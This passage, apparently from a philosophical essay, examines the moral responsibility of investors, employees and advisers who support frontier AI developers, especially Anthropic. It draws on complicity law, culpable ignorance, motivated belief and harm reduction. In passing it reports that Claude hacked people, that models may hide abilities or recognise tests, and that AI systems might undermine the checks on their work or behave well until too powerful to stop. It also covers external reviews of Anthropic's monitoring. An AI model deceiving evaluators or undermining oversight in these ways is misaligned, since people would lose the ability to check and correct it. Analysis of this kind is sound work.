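In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) replied that the objection misunderstands how double effect uses intention. He distinguished types of act from particular acts, so that permissibility under the doctrine would not depend on one person's character. His reply suggests that the prime minister would do better to ask whether any acceptable plan includes the raid. If destroying the factory is enough to justify the raid, it isn't wrong just because the pilot is bloodthirsty.

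Intentions also affect what people do next. If the civilians left the area before the raid, a commander who wanted to destroy the factory would be relieved, but one who wanted to terrorize them would look for another target. Similarly, an investor who wants safety may vote against a rushed release, while the one who wants a yacht votes for it. Scanlon can accept this, because the votes are further acts we can judge separately. He seems right about a single payment, but intentions matter more in a job that lasts years, because they guide thousands of small decisions that nobody else will check.

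Scanlon also allows that intentions can matter when people rely on them. It would be wrong to let a friend explain her election strategy to you if you secretly meant to run against her. Similarly, a founder who raised money from worried donors while mainly wanting to be first would wrong them, even if he spent every dollar on the research he promised.

### Purpose and knowledge in law

Courts have to decide whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen or need only know that they are helping with it. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a ladder to a man who says he will use it for a burglary, and she doesn't care what he does with it. She is probably not an accomplice if the law requires purpose, but she is if knowledge is enough.

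American judges have disagreed about whether someone who knowingly helps with a crime is complicit, or whether the helper must also intend to further it. The Supreme Court treated knowledge as enough in 1870. Judge Learned Hand rejected that view in an influential 1938 opinion, and the Supreme Court leaned toward one view in 1947 and the other in 1949. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, requires "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. Some courts allow a jury to infer purpose from knowledge if the crime is serious, and others accept knowledge if the help was substantial.

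Summers describes a still narrower test from the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whom an international tribunal acquitted on appeal in 2013. Under that test, people were accomplices only if they directed their help specifically towards the crime. The same tribunal rejected the test less than a year later.

Training a frontier model is mostly legal, so these rules don't make supporting an AI developer a crime, but they are a useful comparison. All three employees would meet a knowledge test if they understood the danger. The safety researcher probably wouldn't meet a purpose test, and the sales engineer probably wouldn't either if he only wanted his salary. The pretraining researcher would meet it, because she intends the model to be trained. Her hope that a careful company will win is only her motive, which is no defence in law. For example, someone who deliberately helps a man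 commit murder so that the police will catch him is also guilty of the murder.

A purpose test lets shopkeepers sell ladders without investigating their customers. That is a good reason to limit punishment, but it doesn't show that a shopkeeper who sells one to a burglar does nothing wrong. The burglar's victims would be right to feel that she should have refused, and refusing would have cost her only one sale.

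### What a worried supporter cannot say

In the terms used here, good intentions are a partial excuse because they reduce blame. For example, the early investor scores 6.8 on Lepora and Goodin's grading, but would have scored 3.6 without sharing the developer's purpose. Good intentions are also a reason to trust someone more in future, because a person who wants AI to be safe is more likely to stop helping if the plan isn't working.

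Good intentions do not reduce the supporter's contribution or the danger to everyone else. An engineer who joins to help humanity speeds up the next model just as much as an equally skilled one who joins for the money.

The fear behind these good intentions can also count against a supporter, because someone who took a job out of worry about extinction can't plead ignorance of the danger the way a colleague who never thought about it might.

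## Honest mistakes and culpable ignorance

A supporter who knows that AI is dangerous can still be wrong about whether helping a particular company reduces the danger. People have backed DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in turn as the responsible choice, and they are unlikely to have been right about all four.

A supporter who made a reasonable mistake either did nothing wrong or has a good excuse, so it would be unfair to blame them. It is harder to judge supporters who believed too easily or never checked. Their ignorance may be culpable, meaning they are to blame for it and it does not fully excuse them.

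### Whether blame needs an earlier choice

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read the medical journal that explained it. Smith called his failure to read it a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant when they later do harm. The doctor meant well when he turned on the oxygen, so if he is to blame, it seems to be because of what he failed to do earlier.

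Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman pushed this thought much further. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they are to blame for some earlier failure, such as not checking.
3. If they didn't realise that the earlier failure was wrong, we have to ask the same question about that ignorance.
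4. So blame has to start with something the person knew was wrong when they did it.

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into an AI developer without reading anything its critics have written. On Rosen's view, she is to blame for her mistake only if she thought "I really ought to look into this" and knowingly didn't. He accepted that we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame for anything, because we seldom know whether they saw at the time that they were doing wrong.

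In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there distracts her for hours, and she forgets the dog. She didn't choose to forget it, but most of us would still blame her. Sher thinks people can be responsible for failing to notice what they should have noticed, if the failure comes from their character and attitudes. Elizabeth Harman argues in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that people can be to blame for false moral beliefs even if they did nothing wrong in forming them, because holding such a belief can itself be a way of caring too little about other people.

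Sher and Harman seem closer to the truth. On Rosen and Zimmerman's view, the less a person cared about strangers, the more innocent they would be, because they would less often feel any need to check. They are right, though, that noticing a doubt and suppressing it is worse than never having it. Their argument does little to excuse worried supporters anyway. Nearly all of these supporters have heard that their company may be making things worse, so those who never looked into it generally know that they didn't.

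### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about morality

Almost everyone would excuse a nurse who injects poison from a bottle labelled as medicine, but hardly anyone would excuse one who knows it is poison and thinks there is nothing wrong with killing patients over 90. The first nurse's mistake is about a fact and the second's is about morality. Rosen, unlike Harman, would treat the two alike, since either might have reached their belief without knowingly doing anything wrong.

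Supporters can be mistaken about the facts or about what is morally acceptable. An investor might wrongly believe that a company's safety team can block a release, and that mistake may excuse their support. Another investor might know that the team can't, but believe that risking strangers' lives is fine if the returns are good, which is not an excuse.

The belief that a company "does more good than harm" depends partly on facts, such as how much the company speeds up its rivals, and partly on the moral question of whether it is permissible to endanger people without their consent to lower the total risk. Philosophers who have spent years on the moral question still disagree, so someone who gets it wrong after thinking hard about both sides deserves more sympathy than the second nurse. We can find out which kind of belief a supporter holds by asking whether they would stop helping if they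 learned that the company had raised the risk, since someone who would continue was never relying on the facts.

### A 25 per cent chance of a horrible mistake

In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, urged people to call everyone who works in, funds or defends the industry trying to build superintelligence evil, and to shun them. The commenter also wanted people to later offer a way back to those who blew the whistle on their employers. The commenter argued that nobody would believe warnings about extinction from people too polite to condemn those causing it.

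An Anthropic employee replied that this was an unhelpful way to see people who were mostly either ordinary or deeply principled. The employee thought it fair to condemn particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or making a cowardly public statement, but argued that merely holding such a job usually broke no moral rule, because the people who did so did not believe it caused the harm critics feared. The employee worked on making Anthropic's models more capable and believed that this work reduced the risk of extinction, but put the chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25 per cent.

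The argument about moral rules holds for some of them. Nobody can lie by accident, because lying means saying something you believe is false. But a driver can be reckless while feeling safe, and the main charge against AI developers is recklessness. A sincere belief that the work is safe is a defense against that charge only if the belief is also reasonable.

The 25 per cent also makes it harder to plead ignorance later. If the work turns out to be a disaster, the employee can't say that nobody could have known. They would have to say that it was a good bet, which is a justification, and it depends on the size of the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose that the work lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points if the employee is right. The bet breaks even if the harm done when they are wrong, *h*, satisfies:

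0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × *h*, so *h* = 0.3

If the work would raise the risk by more than 0.3 points when it goes wrong, it is a bad bet even by the employee's own estimate of the odds. The employee didn't say how large either effect might be. They deserve credit for giving a figure at all, since most people in their position don't.

Another participant objected that not knowing the consequences of an act doesn't remove responsibility for them. If you work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, you should help the customers it robbed. That seems true, but owing repair doesn't mean you deserve blame, and nobody can repair an extinction. The employee conceded that people at the leading companies could reasonably be accused of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and thought this might be the main moral failing of many of them. The employee added that most people would share this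 failing. Someone answered that most people don't work at AI companies, and that those who seek out that much power take on a duty to use it well.

Other critics of the companies opposed the call for stigma. One was willing to call the work evil but not the worker, because calling a person evil makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Another pointed out that if you persuade a community to shun someone and turn out to be wrong, you owe that person a great deal. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people the stigma was supposed to deter, said it only made them less willing to talk to those who favoured it. One researcher's reaction doesn't show that stigma fails, and stigma might work better on students who have not yet chosen a career. But the principle that we should blame people for what they did and knew, not for where they work, fits what philosophers have said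 about culpable ignorance.

### The comparison with tobacco

The same employee had claimed that working at an AI company takes less of a moral failure than working for a tobacco company, although AI could do far more harm. The commenter who wanted stigma called this special pleading, noting that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The commenter argued that tobacco workers have a worse reputation only because society has had decades to condemn them.

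The commenter has a good case about the harm. A developer that raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points causes 8 million expected deaths, about as many as cigarettes cause worldwide in a year. But the employee was talking about character, and in judging character it matters that tobacco workers and AI researchers know different things. Someone who markets cigarettes today knows that they kill a large share of lifelong smokers, and can't claim that the work might prevent something worse. An AI researcher may honestly expect to save lives. The employee accepted that anyone who shared the commenter's beliefs and took a typical job at an AI company would be acting worse than a tobacco worker.

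That concession applies to some of the people this argument is about. Someone who thinks their employer is probably making extinction more likely, and stays for the money, is worse than the cigarette marketer.

A better comparison might be with a tobacco employee in 1954. That January, American cigarette companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers, denying that there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research into it. An employee who believed them might have been sincere. But scientists outside the industry had already published alarming evidence, and the employee had an obvious reason to ask whether their trust in the companies came from the evidence or from their pay.

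### Believing what it pays to believe

The mathematician William Clifford opened *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects it needs expensive repairs, but he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, trusts in Providence, dismisses his suspicions about the builders, and sincerely comes to believe the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford says the shipowner "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him", and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

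The shipowner didn't lie to anyone, but he put less effort into examining his doubts than into reassuring himself. Motivated belief usually works this way. People accept a welcome argument at once, look for flaws in an unwelcome one, and stop looking when they reach a conclusion they like. They rarely decide to believe something because it benefits them.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock and colleagues, describes an experiment in which being assigned a side was enough to bias how people read evidence. Pairs of people read the papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, guessed what the judge had awarded, and tried to settle the case. They could earn a bonus for guessing accurately. When they knew their side before reading the papers, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it only after reading. Both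 groups had the same incentives when they negotiated, so the difference came from knowing their side while they read the evidence.

An employee of an AI company has much more at stake. Suppose she has $4 million in shares and thinks that halting the next model would halve their price. She then has a $2 million incentive to conclude that the model is safe enough. Joe Carlsmith was better placed than most new recruits in one way, because he had worked out and published many of his views on AI before he had any stake in Anthropic.

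Readers of the essay in which Carlsmith announced his move in November 2025 argued about this. One asked why he was taking shares at all, since he would be helping to judge Claude's character and could lose a fortune if he concluded that further training was unsafe. The Anthropic employee who hardly ever thought about their own shares admitted to plenty of other biases, which they thought mattered far more. They had a secure, high-status job, mostly spent time with colleagues, disliked hurting people's feelings and enjoyed being in the know. Someone else agreed that friends who all believe the same thing may distort a person's judgement more than money does, but concluded that staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their friends' influence.

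This seems right, and the same person fairly added that it applies to pessimists too. A full-time campaigner against AI companies would lose friends and a job by changing their mind.

Participants suggested or discussed several remedies:

- The company could pay all its staff in cash. Salaries would still depend on the company's survival, but not on its share price.
- It could pay only its safety staff in cash, at the same total value. This seems the best of the proposals, because it protects the judgements that matter most without making safety jobs less attractive.
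- Safety staff could refuse their shares and accept a large pay cut. Carlsmith worried that a general expectation of this kind would push good researchers into making models more capable instead.
- Staff could promise their shares to charity. Another commenter had made a legally binding pledge of half their shares.

A pledge to donate the money reduces the problem of greed, but much of the conflict of interest remains. Someone who has promised $2 million to a charity that saves children's lives may find it even harder to recommend a halt that would cost the charity half of that, and may feel noble about opposing it. One participant thought holding shares could help, because colleagues may listen more to someone who argues for caution at their own expense. That could be true inside the company, but outsiders can't easily tell what is in the company's interest.

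Carlsmith took the criticism seriously. He said the money mattered to him partly because he could give it away and partly for his own security, freedom and family. He planned to keep the shares for the time being and reconsider as he learned more about the job. His answer was honest, but he will be reconsidering while he owns the shares, like the people in the experiment who knew their side before they read the papers.

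### What outsiders can know about Anthropic

How much a supporter should have known depends on how much they could have found out, and supporters of Anthropic can find out a good deal. Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine complaints about the company's conduct over the past year, and Dario Amodei answered it at length. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of them better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked people, which the company later walked back. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying a model. Anyone can read both lists in an hour, so a supporter who has never heard of these disputes can't blame the company's secrecy.

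Outsiders couldn't learn other facts until Anthropic disclosed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such disclosure, from August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons weren't running on conversations with contractors. Someone who praised those filters in January 2026 for covering everyone made an honest mistake, but it would be careless to say the same thing about that period today.

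The disclosure came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The limitations it listed included that its models might have stronger hidden abilities and might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that estimate for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would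 reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A diligent outsider who read all 186 public pages in August could therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. That mistake was excusable until METR published its review on 20 October. The review also undermines the common inference that low risk is a sign that the company's precautions work. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve.

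Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR's evaluators later saw much more. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

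A true public statement can still give outsiders the wrong idea. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a factor of only 1.3.

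Some of this ignorance is nobody's fault, and more reading would not remove it. METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. But people who can't find out whether a company is safe can still avoid claiming to know.

### How much checking is enough

A supporter should check more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm and when checking is easier. A customer with a $20 subscription might reasonably do no more than read the news. An engineer who plans to stay at a company for five years could spend a month investigating it first, which is less than 2 per cent of that time.

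A large donor can ask to see what the public can't, and withhold the money if the company refuses. As Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI showed, the donor also needs advice from people with no stake in the answer. The donor needs to know what an independent review found, not just that one took place. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found the company's case inadequately supported because it rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A donor who knew only that an outside group had reviewed the report might have been reassured.

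Someone who recommends jobs can get evidence that few others can, by asking the people who followed the advice. An adviser who has sent 40 engineers to a developer could ask each of them after a year what they work on. If 30 were hired for safety and now make models more capable, the adviser's belief that the recommendations reduce risk is probably false, and an adviser who never asks is choosing not to find out.

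Employees can learn the most, so they have the least excuse for staying ignorant. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that he didn't know the details of its lobbying. That is a fair excuse for a new recruit, but it would be a poor one after a year at the company. In another online discussion, someone argued that Anthropic's staff have a duty to find out whether its leaders are opposing regulation, and to object publicly if they are. Someone else replied that it can be sensible to risk being misled in order to do good, and said they had taken a secret research job at 23 for that reason. A 23-year-old may be right to take that risk once, but the duty to check continues after the job starts. An employee who puts the chance of a horrible mistake at 25 per cent should be able to say what they might see at work that would raise it to 50.

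## Harm reduction as a justification

A supporter who has studied a company carefully and still wants to help it can't plead ignorance, so they need a justification. Most worried supporters appeal to harm reduction, which means making a dangerous activity less harmful by engaging with it, without trying to stop it at once. Clinics that hand out clean needles do this for heroin users. In the case of AI, the argument is:

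1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not I help.
2. If I help the most careful company, the result will probably be less bad.
3. So it is permissible for me to help.

Some people would go further and say they have a duty to help. If your support would save lives on average and require little sacrifice, withholding it looks like refusing to throw a rope to a drowning stranger. But a duty to reduce the danger would not require you to help any particular company, because you might reduce it just as much by working for a regulator.

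The needle clinic is also easier to justify, because it doesn't supply the heroin and the people it serves are mostly endangering themselves. Someone who funds or builds frontier AI helps produce the danger, and other people bear nearly all of it.

### What a lesser-evil justification needs

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and engineers open a floodgate that saves the town but ruins three farms. Ruining farms is normally wrong, so the engineers need a lesser-evil justification, the claim that an otherwise wrongful act is permissible because it prevents something much worse. Their justification has to meet four conditions:

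- The threat is real. If the forecast showed the river falling, they had no reason to touch the gate.
- Opening the gate is likely to help.
- They have no better option. If sandbags would hold the water back, they should use sandbags.
- The harm is in proportion. They may ruin three farms to save a town, but not to save a car park.

A supporter of an AI company therefore has to show that rivals would build the technology anyway, that the support probably lowers the risk, that they could not do better another way, and that the harm they help to cause is small compared with the harm they prevent. Lepora and Goodin give a strict version of the third condition, allowing complicity when it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

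Proportion is in one respect easier to show for AI than for the floodgate. The farmers lose their land so that other people can keep their homes, whereas superintelligence endangers the same eight billion people whoever builds it. If supporting one company lowers everyone's chance of dying, it doesn't sacrifice anyone for someone else, so even a small reduction might be enough. But it is hard to know whether such support lowers the risk at all.

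### How a faster race can cancel the benefit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 30 per cent chance of building superintelligence first. The risk of extinction is 15 per cent if it does and 20 per cent if a rival does. The total risk is:

0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 20% = 18.5%

A group of investors then raises the careful company's chance of leading by 2 points, to 32 per cent:

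0.32 × 15% + 0.68 × 20% = 18.4%

The investors have removed 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 8 million expected deaths. But their money may also speed up the race, because rivals will raise more to keep up, leaving everyone less time for safety work. If the faster race adds 0.1 points to the risk whoever wins, it cancels the benefit, and if it adds more, the investors have made things worse. If each month of safety work cuts the risk by 0.1 points, as in an earlier example, the investors do net harm by bringing superintelligence forward five weeks.

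Smaller contributions have the same problem, because the benefit shrinks along with the harm. Suppose one engineer raises the company's chance of leading by 0.002 percentage points. That lowers the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, which prevents 8,000 expected deaths. But she cancels that benefit if she also brings superintelligence forward by about 45 minutes. Nobody can measure either effect, so she can't be confident that she does more good than harm.

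Investors can also easily overestimate the five-point difference in risk between the company and its rivals. If the company mostly takes the lead from a rival that is nearly as careful, with a risk of 16 per cent, their investment reduces the risk by only 0.02 points. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they have misjudged the company and it is 5 points more dangerous than its rivals, the average difference is 2 points and the benefit falls to 0.04 points.

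A safety researcher may be able to avoid most of this. If her work lowers the risk from the company's own models from 15 per cent to 14.5, without helping the company to lead, she removes 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.15 percentage points of risk. That is more than the investors removed, and she has added little to the race. She would remove more if rivals copied her methods.

### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

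Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay, written as he was about to join Anthropic, is the fullest defence of harm reduction by someone in that position. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thought no developer had an adequate plan for preventing this, but he still concluded that Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm.

Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe. The plan relied on either luck or getting AI systems that are not yet superintelligent to solve the problem in time. People would have little experience with those systems and would struggle to check their work, which some of the systems might be trying to undermine. He thought that every company on course to build superintelligence was making this bet or a worse one. He also thought that even a selfish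 person would probably be better off if everyone waited at least a few years.

Carlsmith thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, Anthropic included, to build superintelligence yet. But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. One argument for doing so treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing but all would do better if they all stopped. On this argument, each should act as it wants all to act. Carlsmith replied that some competitors seem determined to keep racing whatever anyone else does, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint. He did think a time might come when Anthropic should drop out and turn to advocacy or public safety research, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

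Carlsmith accepted that a new employee usually amplifies whatever the company is already doing, as another rower speeds up a boat whichever way it is heading. But some people's work pushes in a different direction, like the work of a doctor in a brutal prison, and he thought we have to judge each case individually while allowing for bias.

Even if such work has good results, it may still be wrong to take part. Carlsmith left most of this question open. He relied on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic and others at institutions he considers more likely to be harmful. Intuitions about people one knows and admires are weak evidence, because it is hard to think badly of such people. But Carlsmith concluded only that "this institution does net harm" is not enough by itself to show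 that nobody should work there, and the example of the prison doctor seems to prove him right.

His own job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. He acknowledged a good argument that this work matters little for preventing extinction, since the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. He gave several reasons for doing it anyway. A system that obeys badly written instructions could still cause a catastrophe. The wording may also affect how reliably a system obeys and whether people can misuse the system to seize power. He also thought he was unusually well suited to the work.

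Carlsmith said that joining Anthropic meant he felt better about its attitude to safety than about some competitors', but not that he approved of everything the company had done or would do. He believed he was much more worried about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic employee or leader, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. He would not feel obliged to defend the company, or to speak up every time he disagreed with it. He and Anthropic agreed beforehand that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there, and he said that being unable to write freely would be a strong reason to leave.

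Of the four conditions, the essay makes its strongest case on the threat and its weakest on the alternatives. Carlsmith said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that, so readers can't check the condition he found most doubtful. He also acknowledged that he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, which he considered a real downside.

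### The camps for Rwandan refugees

Aid organisations faced a similar choice in 1994. Between April and July, extremists in Rwanda murdered between 800,000 and one million members of the Tutsi minority. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) describes how many of the killers fled abroad when a rebel movement led by Tutsi exiles took power, taking hundreds of thousands of Rwandans with them. Cholera then broke out in the refugee camps in Zaire. By 22 July, the Dutch section of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had announced 10,000 cases and 800 deaths around the town of Goma, according to the charity's chronology (MSF, 2025).

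After the doctors contained the epidemic, they found that leaders responsible for the genocide controlled the camps. These men diverted aid on a huge scale, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and planned to reconquer Rwanda. Lepora and Goodin's book *On Complicity and Compromise* shows how the relief system helped them. The UN refugee agency let them draw up the lists of people entitled to food, which made the food easy to steal. When security got worse, the agency hired 300 people to police the camps and let the leaders choose them.

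One nurse said of her work, "I close my eyes and I treat people." Lepora and Goodin thought the organisations could not say the same, because they knew the killers would take some of whatever they supplied. So the organisations were complicit in the killers' use of the refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin still concluded that it was right to give medical and logistical help at the height of the cholera epidemic.

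In July, that help seems to have met all four conditions. People were dying, treatment would save many of them, nobody could treat them without going through the camps, and the stolen supplies mattered less than the lives. By November the epidemic was over and the killers were growing stronger, so the aid workers' job, though much the same as before, had become much harder to justify.

That month, the organisations in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the refugees, but got none. MSF's French section then left Zaire, followed by Tanzania in December, because it refused to strengthen the killers or make them look legitimate. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. They argued that the refugees still needed help and that there were still ways to loosen the killers' control. The Belgians tried to keep supplies out of the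 killers' hands, while the Dutch collected evidence with which to lobby governments. In July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections saw no improvement and decided to leave too, which they did by the end of the year.

Both choices in November 1994 seem defensible. The French section could leave more easily because others would go on treating patients, and the sections that stayed had specific plans for weakening the killers. A supporter who stays with a reckless AI company should likewise be able to name what they are trying to change, and should notice if it isn't changing.

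However, the doctors had much better evidence than supporters of an AI developer do. They could count the patients they treated and see who was taking the food, whereas a supporter has to guess at both the benefit and the harm. The doctors' work was also plainly good in itself. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is in a similar position, but one who makes the models more powerful is more like someone who repairs the killers' trucks in the hope of gaining their trust.

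### Making a dangerous practice respectable

Reformers have long worried that improving a bad practice will help it survive. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred give the example of animal rights campaigners deciding whether to support better conditions on farms. Better conditions would spare animals some suffering now, but might put "a friendly face" on a practice the campaigners want to abolish. Socialists had the same doubts about welfare reforms that might pacify workers, and civil rights activists had them about gradual change.

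A careful AI company could make the whole industry more respectable. Engineers who would never have worked for a reckless company may join a careful one, and lawmakers may assume that sensible people have the danger under control. Suppose that a worldwide ban would cut the risk of extinction from 18.5 per cent to 5. If supporters make the industry respectable enough to lower the chance of a ban by one percentage point, they add 0.135 points of risk (0.01 × 13.5). That is more than the 0.1 points the investors removed by helping the careful company to lead.

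How much this matters depends on how likely a ban is. Someone who opposes bigger cages because they might delay the end of farming accepts more suffering for today's hens, even though farming may never end. If a ban is almost certain to fail anyway, a supporter of the company can do little to make it less likely. A careful company might also make a ban more likely, as Carlsmith hopes, by giving lawmakers credible evidence of danger. Whether Anthropic has this effect depends largely on what it tells them.

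### A later and larger failure

Safety work could also make the outcome worse even if it succeeds. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you refuse, she will soon fall and perhaps break a few bones. If you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls, and may die. So you shouldn't give her the chalk. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

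1. A serious failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer in this way. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false.

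An optimist would reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt this for three reasons. Every safety measure depends on people and devices that can fail. Preventing every disaster is also much harder than causing one, since causing damage takes no precision. And even if safety usually keeps up with danger, it will sometimes fall behind, and later lapses will do more harm.

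Svarc objected that a related paper by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein had not shown that powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting aims without destroying each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) replied in *AI Survival Stories* that countries are partly held back by what their enemies could do to them, whereas people might be unable to deter far more powerful AI systems. They also pointed out that humanity would have to survive for thousands of years.

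But the argument does not need certain failure. Suppose that without a safety measure, an early accident would kill a million people and end the development of powerful AI for good. With the measure, there is no early accident, but there is some chance *p* of extinction later. The measure costs more lives than it saves if:

8,000,000,000 × *p* > 1,000,000

That is true of any chance above one in 8,000. This should trouble anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent.

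The calculation depends on the early accident ending development. A fall ends the climb, but after an accident an AI company might fix the fault and continue. In that case, forgoing safety measures would lead to both the early accident and the extinction. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. They agree that you should save the village if you can save nothing else, even though the first attack will then be larger, but reply that we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, since an attack on the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

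Much therefore depends on whether an accident would lead to a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that it might, and that preventing accidents could prevent a ban that would have saved us. They recommend preparing to use an accident to get a ban passed. Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is wrong to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never happen. They also doubt that the plan would work. A company could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they demanded a ban after it.

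Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they did not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, which usually involves failing to give help that others expect of you. They wanted only to put more effort into securing effective policy after an accident. That is sensible, but it makes their proposal a much weaker objection to safety work, because someone can try hard to prevent accidents and still have a draft law ready in case one occurs.

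The climber analogy is most useful for telling good safety work from bad. Chalk only helps her climb higher. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, because she could also grab them to slow her fall. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving model resembles a handle. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human feedback arguably made them useful enough to sell, so it looks more like chalk. A halt to development would be like persuading the climber to come down, and one commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* said this was the central safety measure people were arguing for.

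### Opposing the company instead

A supporter who relies on harm reduction also has to consider working against the company. Carlsmith discussed this option in his essay. He considered some form of restraint on AI development extremely important, but thought that people should also learn how to make powerful AI safe, since many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for that work. He was not convinced that outsiders are always better placed to bring about restraint. One reader mistakenly complained that he had ignored the option, and thought Carlsmith could do a great deal as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker for an international treaty.

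With the invented numbers used earlier, raising the chance of a ban by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.135 points, compared with 0.05 points for raising the careful company's chance of leading by the same amount. Someone campaigning for a ban can therefore do as much good as someone supporting the company while shifting the odds by less than half as much, and without speeding up the race. But the odds of a ban may be much harder to shift, especially for some people. A machine learning engineer with no gift for politics, for example, might greatly improve a company's safety tests but be unable to help bring about a treaty.

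Nobody knows how to win such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI, which might mean letting automation speed up for a while. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of worries about labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that a European ban might not change what America or China does, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more people use it.

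Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opposed the AI race by signing the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith told a reader that he had not signed because he wanted to think more about how much public support to require, but that he favoured the right kind of global ban. Employees who say they are only making the best of a race they regret should be willing to say publicly what would end it.

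## Clean hands and integrity

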